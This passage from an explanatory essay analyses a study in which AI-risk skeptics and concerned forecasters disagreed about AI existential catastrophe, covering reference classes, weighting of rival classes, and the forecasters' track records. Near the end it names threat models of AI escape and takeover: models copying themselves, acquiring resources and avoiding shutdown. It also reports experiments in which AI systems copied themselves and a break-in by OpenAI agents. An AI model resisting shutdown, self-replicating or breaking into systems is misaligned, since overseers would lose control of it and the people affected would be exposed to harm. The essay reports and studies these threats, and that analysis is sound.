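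The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited new interest in AI risk from governments and the public. Another cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived. That participant had probably started with too high a rate, which is an easy mistake for anyone who knows mainly about the famous extinctions.

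The groups stayed far apart even though they seemed to understand each other. In a survey at the end, each could summarize the other's arguments well. It is also fairly common for opponents to keep their beliefs after working together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents. About 34% said at least one side had changed its beliefs, 24% said neither had, and most of the others said it was complicated.

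### Two starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to differences that go beyond AI. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals on most continents. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everyone, since humans had survived for so long. The concerned participants thought it was the claim that humans would survive alongside something much cleverer.

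Humanity's long survival is good evidence about dangers that were present throughout, such as volcanoes, but poor evidence about a danger that has only just appeared. *Homo sapiens* has lasted for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries, so Laplace's rule puts the chance of extinction in the next century at 1 in 3,002, or about 0.03%. Neanderthals had also survived for perhaps 300,000 years, so one who applied the rule 45,000 years ago would have got the same answer, even though *H. sapiens* was already in Europe.

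The starting point also affects which outcome seems to need explaining. One concerned participant observed that skeptics list the things that would have to go wrong for humans to die out and multiply their probabilities, while the concerned group does the same with the things that would have to go right for humans to survive. If each list has four items, each with a 50% chance, the skeptics' method puts the risk of extinction at about 6% and the concerned group's puts it at about 94%. Both lists can look sensible, and anyone can make an outcome seem unlikely by splitting it into more steps.

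People with different starting points can also accept the same new evidence without moving closer together. Suppose one forecaster starts at 0.1% and another at 30%, and both then learn something that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten. They end up at about 1% and 81%. The ratio between their odds hasn't changed, and they are further apart in percentage points. The participants in the study had little new evidence, since they mostly read one another's comments.

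Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether the group reasons this way about other subjects, because doing so only for AI may be special pleading. Another reader suggested that people who predict a break with the past need a theory to explain it, whereas skeptics can point out that nothing like it has happened. The displaced species matter to this argument because they give the concerned group a precedent too.

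### When does AI enter the class?

The two groups agreed about how capable AI would become this century but disagreed about how soon it would have the power over humans that humans have over other species.

| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI has as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023 | 2450 | 2045 |
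| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humans within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Any of a wider set of bad outcomes from AI by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Any of the same set between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Any of the same set between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any of the same set over the whole thousand years | 30% | 40% |

"Powerful AI" here means AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The wider set of bad outcomes includes extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. (The medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole.)

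Three of the eleven skeptics thought AI would never have that much power over humans. Others thought gaining it would take centuries, even with powerful AI. They expected some important tasks to keep needing people, as driving had despite years of work on self-driving cars. They also thought AI's physical abilities would lag behind its mental ones, and that people might decide not to use powerful AI widely or might find it too expensive.

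The skeptics could therefore take the species record seriously and still give a low forecast for 2100. The chance of harm is the chance that AI enters the reference class, multiplied by the chance of harm if it does. Suppose both groups infer from the record that the chance of harm after entry is 30%. Someone who puts the chance of entry by 2100 at 90% then gets a 27% chance of harm, and someone who puts it at 1% gets 0.3%. These results are not far from the study's medians of 20% and 0.12%.

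But the skeptics' median date is consistent with a chance of entry well above 1%. If the annual chance were constant and the cumulative chance reached 50% by 2450, the chance of entry by 2100 would be about 12%. With a 30% chance of harm after entry, the forecast would be 3.5%, about thirty times the median skeptic's 0.12%. To produce 0.12%, the chance of harm would have to be about 1%. The same calculation for the concerned group, using 2045 as the median date, gives a 91% chance of entry and a 22% chance of harm. On these rough assumptions, the groups differ about eightfold on entry and more than twentyfold on harm.

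The skeptics may have thought entry this century was much less likely than a constant yearly chance implies. Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, which would probably require very capable AI. The median forecast was 2% among skeptics and 43% among concerned participants, and the highest skeptic forecast was below the lowest concerned one. So the timing of entry explains a large part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it.

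The rest concerns what AI would do with its power. Many skeptics thought killing everyone would be very difficult and doubted that an AI would want to. One asked who in their right mind would bother to exterminate every cockroach on Earth. A concerned participant replied to such doubts that humans shape most of the planet's surface more than other mammals do, and that AI would come to shape it in the same way. Both can be right, since cockroaches do well in cities that humans run.

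This may be why the groups disagreed less about milder outcomes. Their forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 differ by a factor of about 170, but their forecasts of a wider set of bad outcomes differ by less than a factor of five. Some of those outcomes involve people misusing AI, so the closer agreement isn't only about displacement. Still, a skeptic who thinks AI is unlikely to kill everyone may be quite worried about other harms.

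### The reference class problem

Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between classes the *reference class problem*. The Victorian logician John Venn gave the example of an Englishman with consumption who wonders whether to move to Madeira. Suppose nine out of ten English people suffer from living there, but nine out of ten people with consumption benefit. Both figures can be correct, but the man would expect to suffer based on the first and to benefit based on the second.

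In a 2007 paper, *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that changing the definition of probability doesn't solve this problem. Someone who treats a probability as a degree of belief, for example, still needs a reason to believe one number over another, and if that reason is a past frequency, they must again choose a reference class. Hájek's response is to treat all probabilities as conditional. The man has one chance of benefiting given that he is English, and a different chance given that he has consumption. Neither is the single correct chance, and he still has to decide which one to act on.

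A common rule is to use the narrowest class that has enough cases. Venn's patient could look for records of English people with consumption who had moved to Madeira. The rule doesn't work for AI, because no past technology has also been a population of agents more capable than humans. A forecaster therefore has to use the record of technologies, the record of species, or a mixture of the two.

People who discuss forecasting online call the resulting arguments *reference class tennis*, because each side can answer the other's example with another indefinitely. Participants in the study brought up the Industrial Revolution, the economic growth that followed other new technologies, the extinctions after *H. sapiens* arrived, and the fear that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000. A single case can also support both sides. The computer failures of 2000 were mostly minor, which may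 show either that the fear was exaggerated or that programmers had fixed the worst problems in time.

One concerned participant sensibly concluded that if different reference classes give very different rates, nobody should start out extremely confident. That applies to forecasters who are sure of disaster as well as those who are sure of safety. Forecasters can also make some progress by identifying what feature caused the outcomes in their chosen class and checking whether AI shares it.

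### Does the class assume what it should prove?

The argument for classing AI with species is that a newcomer's harm depends on what it does, not on where it came from. Critics can reply that this assumes the point in dispute, and they are right if the class contains only newcomers that took over. A doctor can't estimate a patient's chances by classing his tumor with "tumors that spread", because nobody knows yet whether it will. She has to use something she can observe at the time, such as the tumor's size or type.

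The study's question about power has this problem if we use it to define entry. Once AI has as much power over humans as humans have over other species, humans have already lost control, and we don't need the fossil record to predict that they will be marginalized. The record could then help us forecast only what happens afterward, such as whether people survive. To forecast marginalization, we would have to define entry by something earlier. For instance, AI agents might count as having entered once they outperformed people at research, business and persuasion and worked for months without supervision.

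The past cases would have to meet the same kind of test, so they would include capable newcomers that died out or did no noticeable harm. The rate of harm would be lower, but the cases would no longer be chosen because harm occurred.

Skeptics who class AI as a technology can make the same mistake. People controlled steam engines and telephones, so a forecaster who uses the record of those technologies without adjustment is assuming that AI will remain a tool. Many skeptics in the study did expect that, but the history of steam engines can't confirm a prediction about AI. If both sides estimate the chance of entry separately, they have to state this assumption.

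### Weighing the rival classes

Suppose a forecaster gives 20% weight to a class of newly arrived species, with a 30% rate of catastrophe, and 80% weight to a class of technologies, with a 0.1% rate. The weighted arithmetic average of the rates is about 6%, while the weighted geometric average of the odds gives about 0.3%. The arithmetic average suits this case better, as it did for the species figures earlier.

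Nearly all of the 6% comes from the species, so further evidence that ordinary technologies are harmless would hardly change it. Even with a rate of zero for technologies, the forecaster would have to cut the weight on species from 20% to 0.4% to reach the median skeptic's 0.12%. That means being about 250 to 1 confident that the species record is the wrong guide, which is hard to justify when informed people disagree about it.

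Those figures leave out the chance of entry, which gives the skeptic a better defence. The species record is no evidence about whether entry will happen, so its weight should apply only to what happens afterward. Someone who gives entry by 2100 a 1% chance, puts 40% weight on the species record and expects no catastrophe otherwise gets 0.01 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.12%. With the same weight and a 90% chance of entry, the forecast is about 11%. A forecaster can therefore give the species record a lot of weight and still reach a forecast as low as the skeptics', but that forecast depends on the 1% estimate being right.

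How much weight to give the record after entry is a matter of judgement. People can influence how AI is designed, they are numerous, and AI depends on their help. These are reasons to keep the weight below a half, at least for extinction. But a weight below about a tenth seems too low, because no other reference class contains incumbents that faced a more capable population. The weight should be higher for loss of control, because large numbers protect people less against that than against extinction.

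### The forecasters' accuracy since 2022

Both groups of forecasters underestimated how soon AI would reach at least one important milestone. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. Experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* says a September 2025 follow-up found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to the benchmark results that AI systems achieved. The guide gets the date of the tournament wrong, so this figure may also be wrong, but it is consistent with the Olympiad result.

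Faster progress is a reason to expect AI to enter the class sooner, but it doesn't show how much harm would follow. Suppose the median skeptic moved the date for AI's power over humans from 2450 to 2150. On the earlier assumption of a constant yearly chance, the probability of entry by 2100 would rise from 12% to about 34%. If the skeptic still put the chance of catastrophe after entry at 1%, the forecast of catastrophe would rise only to about 0.3%. The skeptics had already expected powerful AI by 2100, so its early arrival need not change their view of what follows.

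It is also unclear whether people who forecast AI progress well can forecast its effects on humanity. Most evidence about forecasting skill comes from political questions that resolve within two years. Rosenberg and colleagues cite research in which experts forecasting 25 years ahead beat simple extrapolation on some types of question, but were much less accurate than they were over short periods. Karger, who helped run the study, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the experts and the accurate forecasters "might both be wrong".

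The participants had trouble predicting even their own reactions. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how they would change their forecasts if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After about ten minutes on the question, the concerned participants placed this scenario among those that would worry them most. After about an hour, their median forecast of existential catastrophe following such events was 17%, lower than before, though individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

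The participants also looked for events by 2030 that would bring the two groups closer together. The best one they found was METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group concluding that the leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair with forecasts about 23 percentage points apart, learning whether this happened would narrow the gap by only about one point on average. Most of that would come from the concerned participant worrying less if evaluators found nothing.

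AI systems have since copied themselves in experiments, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Those events are relevant to METR's question but don't settle it, because a positive answer requires all three abilities together. A positive answer would be strong evidence that AI was close to entering the class, but we still wouldn't know what would happen to people afterwards.
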